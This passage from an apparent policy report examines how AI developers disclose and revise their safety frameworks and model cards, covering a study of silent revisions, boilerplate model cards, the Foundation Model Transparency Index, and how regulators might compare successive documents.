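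The investor's point of view is even less suited to catastrophic risk. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a disaster that costs the public ten times a company's value costs them no more than one that only bankrupts it. The materiality test, which weighs probability against size, therefore counts only part of the harm. An impact-based trigger would also come late, because a model that could help someone build a weapon might not affect customers or earnings until somebody uses it.

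The second objection, that leading developers are private, is weaker than it was in October 2025, when Strauss and colleagues wrote and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had filed to go public. They blamed the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised the number of shareholders at which a company must start public reporting from 500 to 2,000, or to 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. The count excludes employees paid in shares, and a fund that pools many investors can count as one holder. The researchers would count the people behind such funds and require companies to register once they had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. Anthropic's listing shows that the need for capital can bring a developer under the rules without reform. A developer with a rich parent company or a few large backers could still avoid them.

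The last objection is that more liability may produce worse text. Courts have tended to accept long and vague warnings. The SEC's fraud rules also apply outside its own forms, so once a company's shares trade, a misleading statement in a blog post or system card can support a securities suit if investors rely on it. Alphabet and Meta have written their safety documents under this threat from the start, and Anthropic has done so since its listing in November. Anthropic's lawyers now have a reason to remove the kind of tentative early judgement that it published in July and corrected in September. Comparing its system cards from before and after the listing with OpenAI's over the same period could help show whether they do, but with a single company on each side, the result could only be suggestive.

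## The same methods applied to AI developers' safety documents

In its safety framework, Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 the company changed this to at least every twelve months. Its change log mentions only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so someone who read the log alone would not learn that reviews might become half as frequent. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how common such omissions are by comparing successive versions of safety frameworks with the developers' accounts of the changes.

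### Changes that developers did not announce

Zhu gathered every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, which gave twelve pairs of consecutive versions to compare. Zhu split the frameworks into commitments (statements that the developer will, may or intends to do something) and looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version. This produced 710 cases, including commitments that were new in the later version.

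A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, when it applies, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. This definition is easier to apply than the one in securities law because it does not depend on what a particular reader would consider important, but it gives small and large changes equal weight.

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone, such as a change log or a blog post. A change was "announced" if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was "silent". The silent revision rate has two versions:

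strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published no account of them. The eight revisions with accounts contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%.

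| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
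| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Meta stated one of its most important changes plainly in its change log: the response to a "high" risk rating went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind was less clear about a change to one of its thresholds, which had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version dropped both the number and the dates. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which Zhu classed as a partial announcement. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The new version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentions this.

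Developers replaced nine files without giving them a new version label. Anyone with both versions of a file can find such silent changes, but readers do not always have both. In one of these replacements, in March 2025, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models its framework covers, so the framework no longer covers a model that only equals the best existing ones.

### Which changes developers left out

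Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as weakenings, and without those cases the figure is 70%. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so they don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. With new commitments included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Weakening a commitment can also be sensible, for instance if the old threshold turned out to measure nothing useful.

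By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By Zhu's test, a gap this large would arise by chance 2.2% of the time. But the test treats every change as independent, even though all the changes in a revision share one change log. The gap ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

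The gap almost disappears under the lenient standard, at 33% against 30%. Developers were therefore about equally likely to omit weakenings and strengthenings entirely, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its move to version 3.0, but a reader could identify only 28 of the 86 material changes from them.

### How reliable the coding is

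A Claude model first coded all 710 cases. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three further runs of the model differed from the resulting codes in 249 cases, and Zhu re-examined each of these. The re-examination was then reviewed against a blind re-coding by the same model. Together, these two steps lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate evidently depends on how a coder distinguishes a vague mention from no mention.

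Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty cases. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like the kappa in the incident study, corrects for chance agreement. The models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. Krippendorff considers 0.667 the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The disagreements partly cancelled out, so the models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes.

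The main weakness, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no person coded the changes independently. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputes and held the hypothesis, and all the other coders were Claude models, which may share mistakes. The models were also judging documents written by their own developer, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the sample and instructions. Having two people code the sample separately would increase confidence in the results more than running a model again.

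### Judging commitments instead of counting words

A similarity score of the kind used on 10-Ks would barely drop after Microsoft's change, as with the toy maker's missing "may". It would fall sharply if a developer reworded every sentence without altering any promises. Zhu's method counts Microsoft's change as material but finds no material change in the rewording.

Single words can matter in these companies' other documents too. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI removed "may" from the phrase "we may aggregate" in its European privacy policy and later put it back. Comparing only the first and last versions would not show either edit.

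The unit of analysis still affects Zhu's results. Dividing one commitment into three can make one silent change count as three. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The larger difference from *Lazy Prices* is that Zhu tested whether developers had told readers about a change, while Cohen and colleagues tested whether companies that changed their wording went on to do worse. A high silent revision rate is a fault in itself if readers rely on the developer's account, but nobody has shown that developers with high rates later have more accidents or break more promises.

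### Stock warnings and missing information

In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards and found that developers filled them in unevenly. The study predates the current disclosure laws, so it is now mainly a record of what developers wrote voluntarily.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent of a boilerplate study. It covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026, and found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 75% of them. Many of the safety sections relied on general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without naming a test or a failure. Mamirov and colleagues similarly found a safety evaluation in about 65% of the 100 model cards they examined, though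 it was often superficial.

Chae and colleagues also used a language model to turn each card into a set of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Several developers' cards formed distinct clusters, while a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered. Those developers apparently each reuse a template. The four-word rule for 10-Ks would not detect this, because it flags only phrases that most companies share.

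*ES-Trace* (2026), which scored the model cards of code-writing systems on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, supports the same conclusion. Scores within a family of models differed by at most 0.65 points, while the families' averages ranged from 0.87 to 2.58. Five hundred model cards therefore contain much less independent evidence than five hundred companies' annual reports, and more cards from the same developers would add little.

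Researchers have measured vagueness in safety frameworks by reading them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor had already written down.

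These scores depend heavily on what the researchers chose to read. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers published a reason and quotations for each of their 780 judgements, so readers can check them. But at least six of the twelve developers have since revised their frameworks, so their scores describe old versions.

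### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of omissions is an annual index that scores companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

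Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the 17-point drop in the average score as a fall in openness, though it adds that the criteria had changed. The researchers had replaced many indicators and made others stricter. The list of companies had also changed. Without the four scored for the first time, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so much of the drop may reflect the change in companies.

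Some of the decline is nevertheless real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves. An AI agent helped find documents, and a person checked everything it found.

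The index measures openness in general, and a company gets as much credit for disclosing its water use as for disclosing its risk thresholds. The large American developers score near the middle. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risk would need a shorter list of disclosures and would have to check whether they were true, which the index does not do.

### Twelve developers and eight revisions

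The earlier fraud example assumed 4,000 companies, and SEC staff oversee more than 7,400. Zhu's sample had twelve developers, and only six had published both a revision and an account of it. One of Zhu's tests shows how little a sample this small can establish.

Three of the eight revisions came with a narrative account, such as a blog post, and five with an itemised list. The strict rate was 70% for the narrative accounts and 61% for the itemised ones. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu recalculated it for every possible way of labelling three of the eight revisions as narrative. The number of arrangements is

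8! / (3! × 5!) = 56

In seven of the 56 arrangements, the gap was at least as large as the real one, which gives a p-value of 7/56, or about 0.13. Even if the three narrative accounts had been the worst of the eight, the p-value could not have been lower than 1/56, or about 0.018, because the real arrangement is itself one of the 56. That is below the usual 5% threshold for a single test. But researchers who test three features of the accounts often divide the threshold by three, to 0.0167, and no result from these eight revisions could fall below that.

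Developers also publish new versions at irregular intervals. Anthropic published four updates between April and July 2026, some only four weeks apart, while Naver took two years to replace its first framework. xAI revised a draft after ten days. Companies file 10-Ks every year, so researchers can compare changes over equal periods. With safety documents, the number of changes per version partly reflects how often a developer publishes. SB 53 will not make the intervals equal, because it requires a yearly review but not a new version.

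A developer can also change a model without updating its safety document. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Eight kept public change logs, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek offered successive models under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the safety tests. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence.

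### What could stand in for a share price

The price of shares in Alphabet or Anthropic reflects what investors expect to gain or lose, not the harm to everyone else. There is also no collection of proven violations to learn from, because California and the European Commission gained the power to penalise developers only in 2026. If each of twelve developers had a 1% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, the rate assumed in the fraud example, there would be about one case every eight years. The true rate may be much higher, but even at ten cases a year, it would take decades to match the 939 misstated reports in Walker's data.

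A researcher could instead record whether developers keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Anyone could verify that failure without access to the company. The measure works less well for promises about internal security, which outsiders cannot observe. A developer could also improve its record by promising less.

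Researchers could also use corrections to safety documents to identify misreporting, as they already do with restated accounts. Abraham and Bucknall point out that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in its earlier reporting. However, counting corrections against developers would punish those that admit mistakes. Counting only errors that outsiders found first would be fairer.

Outside evaluators with access to a company could find errors in its safety documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out how evaluators and developers might agree on access, timing and publication, and warns against redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable to the developer. If evaluators asked the same questions at each company, the number of statements they contradicted could be used as an outcome measure. It would cover few companies, but the evaluators would explain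 what was wrong in each case.

Incidents are the outcome that matters most. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting harm after models are released, partly because even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every accident. California's reporting system keeps individual reports confidential, so for now only the state could compare them with what a developer has published. The state could also compare the public documents with the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must send it.

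### Reading every document

The small number of AI developers rules out most of the statistics, but it also removes the main reason for using them, because reviewers could read every document. The SEC needs to rank companies because just under 300 employees cannot read every filing. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came to little more than 100 pages in total. System cards are longer, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 is over 200 pages. Even if twelve developers each published five documents of that length a year, six people could read them all by each reading eight pages per working day.

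Software would then only have to find the passages on a subject and set the old and new wording side by side. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) took this approach, using a script to find passages that had changed in 48 companies' policies on reporting security flaws. The researchers then read those passages and identified 205 changes related to AI. False alarms matter much less here than in fraud detection, because each one takes a reader only a minute to check.

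Developers could make the comparison easier. SB 53 requires them to justify a material change, and the European Code of Practice calls for a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every altered commitment, which Zhu proposes making compulsory. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for revisions after. There is no sign yet that the duty to justify changes has made them easier to find, but eight revisions are too few to tell.

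A marked-up copy would meet the proposed duty. Anthropic publishes one for most of its recent revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest of them. When Zhu traced the update from 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but a reader could have identified only three from the two written summaries. A marked-up copy also shows every trivial edit, such as corrected punctuation, so someone still has to decide which edits matter.

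Missing a passage is the more serious error for this kind of software, since nobody will look for a change that the program did not display. A regulator can measure how often this happens by having staff read a few pairs of documents in full, without the software, and count the material changes that the program missed.
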